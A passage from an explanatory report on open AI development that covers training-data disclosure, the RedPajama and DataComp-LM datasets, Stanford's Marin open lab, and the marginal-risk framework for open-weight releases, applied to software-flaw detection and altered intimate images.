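Outsiders cannot determine how much Kimi K3 learned from Claude, partly because Moonshot published the model's weights without its training data. Most open-weight releases also omit the training data. Nobody can tell from the weights which documents led to a given answer. If a model repeats a false claim about a drug, a researcher who has the training data can search it for the claim and train another model without those pages. A researcher who has only the weights can see the error and try to correct it, but has to guess at the cause.

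Undisclosed training data also makes test scores harder to trust. A model may have memorised a test's questions and answers if they appeared in its training data, a problem called test contamination. In an interview with Air Street Press in late 2024, Percy Liang gave the example of GPT-4, which had a perfect score on programming-contest problems from before 2021 and scored zero on newer ones. Liang had also co-written a study of 30 language models, which found that the developers of only nine had published enough information to show whether the models' scores were meaningful.

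Rebuilding a model from scratch requires its training data. In early 2023 many people wanted to rebuild Meta's LLaMA because its licence ruled out commercial use. The LLaMA paper listed seven sources of training text and described each in about a paragraph. Together AI, with Stanford and other partners, started RedPajama to recreate the data from those descriptions and let anyone use it, including businesses.

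### How the first version rebuilt LLaMA's data

RedPajama's first dataset came out on 17 April 2023, five weeks after Alpaca, and contained about 1.2 trillion tokens. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) list the dataset's sources and the details they had to guess because Meta's description of its training data left them unclear.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | What Meta's description left open | What the RedPajama team did |
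|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 878 | Which snapshots, and how the quality filter worked | Chose five snapshots and built its own filter |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 175 | Nothing listed | Used an existing public copy |
| GitHub (program code) | 59 | How to spot low-quality files | Wrote its own rules, such as dropping files with a line of over 1,000 characters |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 28 | Nothing listed | Removed preambles, comments and bibliographies |
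| Books | 26 | How to find duplicates | Removed near-identical books |
| Wikipedia | 24 | Which copy | Used the copy from March 2023 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 20 | Nothing listed | Kept the 28 largest sites |

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web, and reproducing this part required the most guesswork. Meta had used five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020. The RedPajama team took one from each year between 2019 and 2023, so at least three of its five cannot have been in LLaMA's data. The team then ran CCNet, published software that removes duplicates and sorts pages by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts their text, and discarded the group of pages that the model predicted worst.

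Meta had also used a filter that favoured pages like those Wikipedia cites as references. To reproduce it, the RedPajama team extracted 38 million web addresses from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 pages and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. The team then chose a passing score that left about as much text as Meta had reported, so the similar size of the two datasets is not evidence that they contain the same pages.

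### What the models trained on it showed

To test the copy, the team trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. On HELM, a collection of tests from CRFM, the larger base model averaged 43.1 points, compared with 47.2 for LLaMA 7B. The RedPajama model did about as well as LLaMA on tests where a model writes its own answer, and lagged only on tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made answers.

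Weber and colleagues suspect two causes for the gap. Their data probably differed from Meta's, and they had to adjust the weights in smaller steps because Summit's chips were too old for the number format that modern training normally uses. The experiment changed both the data and the hardware, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The project released ten intermediate versions of the 7B model along with the final one. It trained its chat model on openly licensed conversations instead of answers from OpenAI's models, so the model did not inherit Alpaca's restrictions. For an instruction-tuned version, the team searched the instruction data for overlap with HELM and removed 137 of 1,069 tasks, according to Together AI's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023). Outsiders can repeat that check because the data is public.

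The dataset had more influence than the models. People had downloaded it more than 190,000 times by October 2023. Weber and colleagues name Apple's OpenELM, Salesforce's XGen, Snowflake's Arctic and the Allen Institute's OLMo among the models that used RedPajama data.

### Why the second version kept the unfiltered web

The first version of RedPajama was a fixed mixture, and Meta had made most of the decisions behind it. For the second, released in October 2023, the team left those decisions to the user. It processed 84 Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2023 in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, which gave 113 billion documents and more than 100 trillion tokens. The team kept low-quality pages and calculated 46 quality signals for the higher-quality part of the collection, about 50 trillion tokens.

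The signals include a page's word count, how much of it repeats, how closely it resembles Wikipedia or books, and whether it duplicates another page. A developer combines them into a filter. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023) cites rules DeepMind used for its Gopher model as an example. These reject any page that has fewer than 50 or more than 10,000 words, or whose average word length is under three or over ten characters. Together AI advises filtering the collection before training on it.

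To test the effect of filtering, Weber and colleagues trained 468-million-parameter models on different versions of the same web snapshot. A model trained on the unfiltered text averaged 36.4% across a set of benchmarks. Removing near-duplicates and applying the full Gopher rules raised the average to 37.6%, while removing only exact duplicates lowered it to 36.2%. These differences are small, and many of the tests are too hard for models this small to show much difference.

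The ranking also depended on the measure. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted text from a varied collection of sources better than the model trained with the Gopher rules, but it answered fewer benchmark questions correctly. This supports the decision to publish signals instead of a single finished dataset. At 1.6 billion parameters, models trained on data from two filters averaged 50.0% and 47.9%, while a model trained on RefinedWeb, a web dataset that others had already filtered, averaged 52.0%.

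### Who did what

Together AI announced RedPajama and published the datasets. It says it had help building the first one from the company Ontocord.ai, the DS3Lab at ETH Zurich, the Université de Montréal, the non-profit LAION, and two Stanford groups, CRFM and Christopher Ré's Hazy Research. Together AI does not say who did which part of the data work, but it is more specific about the models. A Montréal laboratory, LAION and EleutherAI provided computing time on Summit from an existing grant, and EleutherAI also supplied the training code. Stanford contributed HELM and, with Together AI, FlashAttention, a technique that makes training faster.

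Together AI and Stanford are closely linked. Liang and Ré founded the company in 2022 with Vipul Ved Prakash and Ce Zhang, according to AI Engineer's *Agents at Scale*. The RedPajama paper has 19 authors, and 13 of them, including all three from Stanford, list Together AI as an affiliation. Liang is also an adviser to Common Crawl, the source of most of RedPajama's text, according to that organisation's *Percy Liang*.

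Together AI earns money by helping customers adapt and run open models, so Liang, who co-wrote the 2024 marginal-risk paper, has a commercial as well as an academic interest in openness. In the Air Street interview, which disclosed his role at the company, he denied any trade-off between openness and safety.

### Levanter and DataComp-LM

RedPajama's comparison with LLaMA was inconclusive because too many things differed at once. CRFM addressed part of this problem in June 2023 with Levanter, a program for training foundation models. Large training runs often stop and restart, for instance when a cloud provider takes back its machines, and small differences in the order of data or in random numbers can then change the outcome. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) report that Levanter produces the same model, down to the last bit, when the code and data are the same, even after interruptions. A researcher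 who changes one ingredient can therefore be more confident that the change caused any difference in the result.

Researchers from 23 institutions, including Stanford, compared training datasets in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). They fixed the model design, training code and settings at each of five sizes, so that only the dataset varied. They ran 416 experiments, drawing on a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl.

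The team's best filter was a simple classifier trained to recognise helpful answers. Its examples came from an instruction-tuning dataset and a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The team kept the top 10% of pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on this text scored 64% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 57% for the best earlier model with open data. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing power to train.

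The experiments also cast doubt on the mixture RedPajama had worked to reproduce. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers in LLaMA's proportions helped models trained on weaker web data, but it lowered the main score from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web data had already gone through the new filter. The researchers tried this only with models of 1.4 billion parameters and did little to measure how much results vary between runs.

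Because they had the data, the team could also test for contamination. They removed the MMLU questions they could find in their training text and retrained a model. It scored 52.7%, up from 51.8%, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain the dataset's strong results. Stanford researchers later used both Levanter and the DataComp-LM data in the Marin project.

### Books3 and the legal cost of disclosure

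The RedPajama team also took on a legal problem by following Meta's recipe. LLaMA's training data included Books3, a collection of pirated books. The team included it too, then took it down over copyright. As with withdrawn model weights, people who had already downloaded the data still had their copies.

Companies that used RedPajama have since faced lawsuits. In September 2025 the authors Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple, accusing it of training on Books3. Their complaint cites Apple's own disclosure that it used RedPajama, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025). Two other authors sued Salesforce over Books3 the following month. A similar case against Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, which used RedPajama for its MPT models, has a hearing on 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing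 in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

The Apple case illustrates why companies hide their sources. Naming datasets gives potential plaintiffs evidence, which makes a developer easier to sue. Liang told Air Street Press that fear of litigation and competition were both reasons for secrecy.

Courts have so far treated training more leniently than piracy. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a pirate library was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Also in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case thirteen authors brought over Llama. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the court had no evidence of harm to the market for their books, so authors with such evidence might do better. The thirteen have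 asked for permission to appeal.

These rulings do little to reassure people who publish datasets, because a public dataset gives the full text to everyone who downloads it, while a company can train on a book without sharing copies. The RedPajama team limited its GitHub code to projects with permissive licences and asks users to respect the licence of each source. In its paper, the team also disclaims liability for copyright infringement and privacy violations, which leaves much of the risk with users.

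Website owners are also restricting access to their text. Liang said in 2024 that 5–7% of previously available training data had become restricted within a year, and that the share was 20–33% for valuable sources such as news sites and social media. Future open datasets may therefore have less text to use, while companies that can afford licences can still buy some of the restricted data.

### Harmful and personal content

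The second version of RedPajama has 113 billion documents, too many for any team to read. Its developers counted how often each page used terms from a public list of obscene words and flagged pages from websites on a blocklist. They left these pages in the collection, so users have to remove them. One blunt rule for doing so, used for C4, rejects any page that contains even one listed word, which can also exclude harmless pages, such as those on sexual health.

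The two signals mostly concern sexual and offensive material. They do not identify dangerous technical instructions, and Weber and colleagues did not analyse how much personal information the data contains. Li and colleagues likewise left most work on safety to later versions of DataComp-LM. Researchers have found worse material, child sexual abuse images, in a large public image dataset. Publishing a dataset lets outsiders discover such material and press for its removal, but anyone who downloads the data before then may receive it too.

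## How the Marin lab builds models in public

RedPajama and DataComp-LM gave outsiders training data, but outsiders cannot tell from the data alone how a developer turned it into a model. The developer also decides how often to repeat each source, how fast to adjust the weights and what to do when a run goes wrong. Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, publishes these decisions as it makes them. In *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) call Marin an "open lab" because it shares its code, data, settings and training logs as well as its finished models.

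This way of working is called open development. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, notes that earlier fully open projects such as BLOOM and OLMo had already published logs and intermediate versions of their models. Marin goes further by publishing during training, when a run can still fail.

A Marin experiment starts as an issue, a page on the software site GitHub where the team explains what it wants to try and anyone can comment. The team then writes the experiment as a script, which others can review on GitHub. Before a large run, the team also registers a forecast. During training, the results appear publicly on Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs. Afterwards, the team publishes its conclusion, even if the idea failed. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* includes a test of a known method for carrying settings over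 from small models to large ones, with the verdict "not worth it compared to our heuristic version".

### The 8B model and its changing recipe

Marin's first goal was to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model. The team copied Llama's architecture and trained on chips that Google provided for free. Marin's retrospective divides the training run into five phases, none of which the team had planned.

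The team started with a mixture that was 92.6% DataComp-LM web text. When that text began to run short, the team tried a cooldown, in which a developer makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights and usually feeds in better data. The team then found it had more time, so it made the adjustments larger again and switched to Nemotron-CC, a larger web dataset. A second cooldown completed the run at about 12.7 trillion tokens.

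To choose data for the cooldowns, the team ran small experiments on a mostly trained model. It briefly continued training on 70% ordinary web text and 30% text from a well-regarded source, such as scientific papers or Wikipedia. The model got better at predicting that kind of text but worse at benchmark tasks. The best results came when half of the added text was from FLAN, a collection of tasks with answers. Marin attributes the worse benchmark results to papers and encyclopedias having few passages in a question-and-answer format. This may also help explain why adding such sources to well-filtered web text lowered scores in the DataComp-LM experiments.

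The retrospective includes the team's mistakes, such as training the model throughout the first phase with some settings meant for Llama 2 instead of Llama 3.

Marin released the 8B model in May 2025. It beat Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 tests and tied on two, with an average score of 66.6 against 65.3. Marin warns about all these scores because questions from many of the tests appear in the public datasets it used. Llama 3's training data had the same problem.

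### Following the 32B run through the public record

In June 2025 the team began training a model four times as large, with only one full-time engineer. Much went wrong, and Marin's retrospective on the run links each attempted fix to its GitHub issue.

| GitHub issue | What the team tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1295 | Use the 8B recipe for a 32B model | Training became unstable and broke down around step 80,000 |
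| 1390 | Rebuild the records of the algorithm that adjusts the weights | The run was stable for a few thousand steps, then relapsed |
| 1380 | Use a different algorithm, Muon | The instability returned slightly later |
| 1395 | Add a component called QK-Norm | The instability disappeared |
| 1529 | Run a first cooldown | The team found test questions in the data and a fault in how it shuffled the data |
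| 1581 | Run a second cooldown with both faults corrected | This produced the final model |

The team noticed the instability in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss should fall steadily, but it kept jumping. People who followed the public log disagreed about whether this mattered, and some told the team that the run was doomed. The team followed a tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini and made the software skip unusually large changes to the weights. This and similar measures made the jumps less severe but did not stop them.

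QK-Norm solved the problem by rescaling some of the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier words matter. The team added it to the weights from step 80,000 instead of starting again, and the loss recovered after about 10 billion more tokens. The team admits it left QK-Norm out at first through "hubris", because its 8B model had trained well without it.

After the first cooldown, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The team discovered that it had accidentally trained the model on the test's own questions. It had already changed its code to exclude them, but an old copy remained on its computers. Memorising questions normally raises a score, but this copy used a different format from the test, and the model did badly on the usual one. After the team replaced the questions with other mathematics data, the score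 rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

Because the data is public, outsiders can check the team's explanation. With only the weights, they might have concluded that the model was simply bad at mathematics.

The finished model averaged 65.2 across 19 tests. OLMo 2 32B, previously the best fully open base model, averaged 63.2, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 68.1. In a larger set, Marin's model beat OLMo 2 on 32 of 42 tests, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). A month later, the Allen Institute, which had a much larger team, released Olmo 3. That model tied with Marin's overall but was clearly better at mathematics and coding.

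### Delphi and forecasts made in advance

The team had improvised during the 32B run, but improvising becomes expensive with larger models. It therefore built Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe on increasing amounts of computing power. The team used the smaller models to calculate a scaling law, a formula that relates computing power to loss, and forecast the largest model's loss before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 300 times as much computing power as the runs used for the forecast. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction, according to Marin's *About Delphi*.

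A developer that registers a forecast in public cannot quietly choose a more flattering target later. An accurate forecast of a model's quality also helps a team decide whether the model is worth training.

However, loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. On many benchmarks, small models score no better than guessing, even as the probability they assign to the right answer rises steadily. Delphi forecasts that probability, then uses results from other models to convert it into an expected score. The team has done this for general knowledge, programming and mathematics. To know in advance whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a developer would need a similar forecast for that ability.

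Marin's later models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model hold a lot of knowledge while using only a fraction of its parameters for each token. The label "535B-A23B" means that a model has 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token.

| Model | Training tokens | Final loss compared with the forecast |
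|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model, 25B | 0.6 trillion | Within 0.2% |
| 129B-A16B | 1 trillion | Within 1% |
| Snowball, 67B-A2B | 10 trillion | Within 1% |

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the preregistered loss for the 129B model as 2.252. A 1% error in the predicted loss is larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows.

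### The move to Open Athena and the donated chips

By the end of the 32B run, Marin had reached the limit of what one full-time engineer could do with borrowed machines. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Jeff Hammerbacher then offered to bring the project into Open Athena, the nonprofit he runs. Hammerbacher, David Siegel and two others had founded the nonprofit in 2024 to give academics access to frontier AI. Marin joined in 2025 and grew from one full-time employee to ten within about a year. Open Athena now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers.

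Donors supply Marin's computing power. Google's TPU Research Cloud provided the chips for the earlier models, and the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Lori Huang paid for the chips used in the 535B run. Google and Nvidia both make AI chips and stand to gain if more organisations train and run their own models. The gifts don't necessarily influence Marin's research, but the lab could lose its largest experiments if a donor withdrew support.

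### The 535B run

The donated hardware also shaped the 535B model. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from 15 July and wanted the best model it could finish by December. More preparation could make training more efficient but left less time to train. The team planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve.

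The team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens of training data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team removed 2.1 trillion tokens of duplicates and then every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark answer. The second step guards against a repeat of the GSM8K mistake, although it can miss reworded questions. The team sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, and trained about 1,000 small models on different mixtures to estimate which would produce the best benchmark scores. Because the team used those benchmarks to choose the mixture, the final model's scores on them may somewhat overstate its ability.

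Before the main run, the team trained four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the full run's computing power. According to 虎嗅网, the team found a sign of instability in these tests and corrected it before launch.

Training started in mid-August 2026. The team registered a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. It based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the forecast as a minimum because the team would keep improving the model during the run. In early September, Hall reported that the results were matching the predictions and called the run "almost boringly" smooth.

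Pretraining ended on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. If the run was as predictable as Marin's two earlier mixture-of-experts models, its final loss should be within about 1% of the forecast. But the team changed the data mixture during the run and lengthened the passages the model could process, so a loss below the forecast could come from those changes rather than an error in the scaling law.

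The pretrained model is not yet a finished assistant. Marin planned to post-train it next, and Dial describes it as a base on which Open Athena and others can develop fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### How far Marin trails other open models

Snowball is the first model that Marin seriously post-trained. Open Athena released it in October 2026. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size and puts it at about the level of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Snowball ranked slightly higher than GPT-OSS on average across Marin's chosen benchmarks, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

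The estimate compares Snowball only with similar models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has over 40 times as many parameters, so the gap between Snowball and the strongest open-weight models is probably larger. The 535B model may narrow that gap.

Marin is improving quickly, though. Snowball's base model used a tenth of the computing power of the 32B model and beat it on the tests Marin had used for the older model's launch. Feuer attributes part of the remaining gap to post-training, where open software is immature and little good data is public. Some other laboratories buy private datasets, which a fully open project could not publish.

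Open development has also been slow to attract outside contributors. Marin had been public for more than a year before researchers from outside Stanford and Open Athena contributed substantially to one of its models, Snowball. Researchers at Berkeley, for instance, improved Snowball's ability to carry out tasks on the command line.

### Landay's case that weights are not enough

In July 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba brought open-weight models closer to the best American ones, and US officials debated whether to restrict Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions". James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, agreed with the letter but thought the signatories should have asked for more. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he says that releasing a model without its data and code is "open distribution"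 and doesn't make it an open model.

Landay wants developers to release their training code and tools, along with the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. Without these, he argues, researchers cannot study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, check how fairly it represents different groups, or test new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears. He adds that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from published research that others could build on.

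The evidence supports his description of current practice. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Stanford researchers and colleagues elsewhere publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the researchers had changed some of the criteria since the year before. Developers were especially secretive about training data and computing power.

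IBM scored 95 in the same edition, so a commercial developer can be highly transparent. But developers earn points mainly for disclosure, and they can describe their data without letting anyone download it. A high score is therefore not enough to meet Landay's standard.

Landay thinks universities should build leading-edge open models because they can plan beyond a product cycle and pursue questions that bring in no revenue. Marin's history only partly supports this idea. A university started the project, but it grew into a ten-person lab only after moving to a separate nonprofit. A chip executive's foundation paid for the computing power for its largest model. Mozilla gives a more encouraging example from Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

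Publishing everything also does not let everyone repeat the work. Over the planned 80 days, the 535B run would have used almost 1.5 million chip-hours, compared with 24 for fine-tuning Alpaca. Most researchers will have to rely on Marin's logs and smaller models.

### Safety research that needs the full record

Weights are enough for many kinds of safety research. A researcher can test whether a model helps with dangerous requests, examine its internal activity or measure how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals. Other questions require the training record:

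- **Where a behaviour came from.** Marin's software can retrieve the exact data a model saw at any step, so a researcher can look for the documents that taught it something harmful.
- **Whether removing data removes an ability.** Researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their data includes, say, papers on dangerous viruses. If the ability disappears, a developer may be able to prevent it without relying on refusals that users can undo.
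- **When a behaviour appeared.** Delphi includes versions saved during training. For Snowball, Marin also tracked more than 100 post-trained versions with their data and code, which could help a researcher find the step that introduced a fault.
- **Whether a safety test is valid.** A model that has read a test during training may behave well on it and badly elsewhere.

Marin's release safeguards appear light. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's documentation for one Delphi model, states that the model has had no safety alignment and calls it a research artifact. Marin also released an instruction-tuned version of its 8B model. The ten tests it reports for that version measure abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and programming, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests. Marin licenses the 8B models under Apache 2.0, which does not prohibit particular uses.

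Marin's openness currently adds little risk beyond that of other open-weight models. Someone looking for help with a crime can already download a stronger model, and could fine-tune away any refusals Marin added to its own.

A recipe poses a different risk from weights, because others can use it to build more capable models. Solaiman's warning about publishing training details applies here. Hall reports that the method behind Marin's 129B model was 3.6 times as fast in practice as the one behind Delphi. A government or company with plenty of chips but little expertise could save months by copying the faster method and learn from the published failures which approaches to avoid.

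Marin has two good answers to this objection. Many of its techniques, including QK-Norm and Muon, were public before it used them, and a recipe for a large model is of little use without a lot of hardware. Marin can also point out that its models trail those of other open developers, but that defence will weaken if it gets closer to the frontier, as it aims to.

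## How the marginal-risk framework works

The Alpaca and Marin teams can both defend their releases by arguing that these add little to what people already have. Such arguments are easy to make and hard to check because the person making them chooses what to compare the release with. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure that requires an analyst to state these choices. They presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper, which argues for a point of view.

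The Stanford researchers compare open-weight models with closed models or existing technologies such as web search, and count only the added risk of intentional misuse. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief that several of them published two months before their paper, already recommended this comparison, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes. Their paper turned the recommendation into a procedure by borrowing from threat modelling, a computer security practice in which engineers work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what already protects it.

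### The six steps

An analyst applies the steps to one misuse vector at a time, because a model can add a lot to one kind of harm and nothing to another.

The analyst first identifies the threat by naming the misuse, describing how someone would carry it out, and specifying the likely attackers and their resources. The attackers matter because a lone hacker works differently from a government agency. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. These groups also help one another, as when a professional team strips a model's safeguards and shares the result with people who lack the skill to do so. Analysts who skip this step often lump different threats together. "Cybersecurity risk", for example, can mean writing malicious software or finding flaws in other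 people's software, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

Next, the analyst estimates the existing risk, which is how much of this harm happens without open-weight models. Criminals, for example, sent fraudulent emails long before language models could write them. An analyst who doesn't know how common such emails already were may count every one written with an open-weight model as new harm, even if the sender would otherwise have written it by hand.

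The third step covers existing defences, both technical, such as spam filters, and legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so the damage from AI-written messages may not rise in proportion to their number. Leaving out defences exaggerates the danger in a case like this, but it can also hide a danger, because a defence that works now may fail under a heavier load. Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated abuse images could overwhelm the police.

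In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk. The model may only duplicate what people can already do, add a danger that existing defences handle well, or create a danger that is new or that those defences cannot handle. To distinguish these cases, the analyst must choose a baseline, either the world as it is or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through an API. If the baseline is a closed model, the analyst must also check how well its safeguards work, since users can sometimes trick it into answering requests it should refuse. Without this step, a study may show that a model can do something harmful without showing that its release makes anything worse.

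Such evidence is hard to collect. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that researchers struggle to track the spread and effects of open-weight models because people use them in so many separate places. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a closed one whose developer monitors its use.

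The fifth step is to estimate how easily people could defend against any new risk. They can strengthen old defences or build new ones, sometimes using the same models. Researchers have used language models, for instance, to detect disinformation and to improve fuzzers, which are programs that find bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. An analyst who skips this step in effect assumes that nobody will react to the release.

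Finally, the analyst lists the uncertainties and assumptions. These include how fast models will improve, how much cheaper they will become to run and how quickly attackers will adopt them. Readers need this list to know when a conclusion is out of date, and it helps them see whether two analysts disagree about the facts or only about the future. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test a model again whenever they materially change its training data, training methods, tools or form of release.

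### Marginal risk as a formula

Kapoor and colleagues explain marginal risk in words. The following formula is this report's own way of writing the idea:

**Marginal risk = expected harm with open release − expected harm under the baseline**

Both terms describe the situation after defences have responded. An analyst calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adding up the results. This follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* allows for this by defining marginal risk as the extent to which a release would "increase or decrease" a given risk.

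An example with invented numbers shows how much marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose criminals attempt a certain online fraud 1,000 times a year, and each success costs the victim $10,000. They succeed 2% of the time with only web search, 4% with closed models, which refuse some of their requests, and 5% with an open-weight model.

| Tools available to the criminals | Successful frauds | Expected harm | Marginal risk of open release against this baseline |
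|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 20 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Web search and closed models | 40 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Web search, closed models and the open-weight model | 50 | $500,000 | |

An opponent of the release could put its marginal risk at $300,000 and a supporter could put it at $100,000, and both would be correct. The larger figure includes all the harm that AI models add to this fraud. The smaller one counts only the harm added by publishing the weights when closed models are already on sale, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing between offering an API and releasing the weights. If an equally capable open-weight model were already available, the marginal risk against that baseline would be about zero.

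The $100,000 marginal risk also depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. If the safeguards blocked all help with the fraud, closed models would help criminals no more than web search does, and the marginal risk of open release would rise to $300,000. If criminals could easily get around the safeguards and succeed 5% of the time, the marginal risk would fall to zero. Kapoor and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer.

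Now suppose banks introduce a check that stops 40% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed. The expected harm falls to $300,000 with open release and to $240,000 with closed models, so the marginal risk is now $60,000. An analyst who applied the check only to the open release would get a marginal risk of minus $100,000 and might conclude that publishing the weights prevents fraud. That conclusion would be right only if the banks would not have introduced the check without the release. The analyst should also count what the check costs the banks and their customers.

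The example keeps the number of attempts fixed, but a cheap model that runs without supervision might attract more criminals or let each of them try more often. If attempts doubled after the open release and 5% still succeeded, the expected harm before the banks' check would be $1 million.

Analysts rarely have such figures, so they use substitutes. Tse and colleagues compare a new model's abilities with those of the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for a release that exceeds the closed frontier, standardised evaluations for one that matches it, and lighter measures for one well below it. This is practical, but comparing abilities can be misleading. A closed model may be better at planning an attack and still give attackers little help because its safeguards work, so a weaker open-weight model without effective safeguards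 could add considerable risk.

### Finding flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to two kinds of misuse and described both analyses as preliminary. The first kind was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software. They concluded that open-weight models added little risk in this area at the time.

Possible attackers range from individual hackers to groups working for governments. They already have an advantage because they need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to protect against all of them. Before language models arrived, attackers could already find flaws with fuzzers and use Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a system's security, to help automate the search. Defenders run the same kinds of tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure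 does not expose everything.

The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open-weight models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly could do it, but it was unclear whether these relied on open-weight models.

A closed model would not necessarily have prevented such use. Its developer can monitor requests, but a programmer checking their own code and a criminal looking for a way in may make the same request. In the paper's example, ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the flaw in a piece of code that copies data without checking whether there is room for it. This is only one example, but it shows why the choice between an open and a closed model may matter little for this task.

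On ease of defence, the authors expected language models to help defenders as earlier tools had. They cited research that used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google's use of them to explain how malicious files work. They also argued that defenders benefit more than attackers from automated analysis because they have better access to their own systems.

This conclusion rests on three assumptions, which the paper states:

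- Defenders will continue to have better access than attackers to the best detection tools, including those based on open-weight models.
- Defenders will invest in using these tools.
- The balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically as models improve.

A year later, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the paper's co-authors, helped cast doubt on the last two in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025). That paper uses the concept of marginal risk to review AI's effects on cyberattacks and defences. It concludes that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, although a coordinated effort could eventually reverse this.

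After a defender finds a flaw, someone still has to write a correction, test it and install it on every affected machine. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of 471 days for the average time hospital systems take to install corrections, and they found no research on using AI for installation. Attackers can also use most defensive tools, since a program that finds flaws for a system's owner can find them for an intruder.

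These findings do not directly contradict the 2024 conclusion, because Guo and colleagues used a different baseline. They compared AI with traditional methods of attack, whereas much of the 2024 argument was that closed models would help an attacker about as much as open-weight ones. AI could make attacks considerably worse even if publishing the weights added little. But if attackers do have the advantage, any help they get from open-weight models beyond what closed models provide will do more damage. The low estimate therefore applies only to the models and defences of early 2024.

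### Altering intimate images

The paper's second example is digitally altering a photograph of someone to make it sexually explicit without that person's consent. The authors found considerable marginal risk in this case. The people who do this are typically individuals or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and their targets include both acquaintances and public figures.

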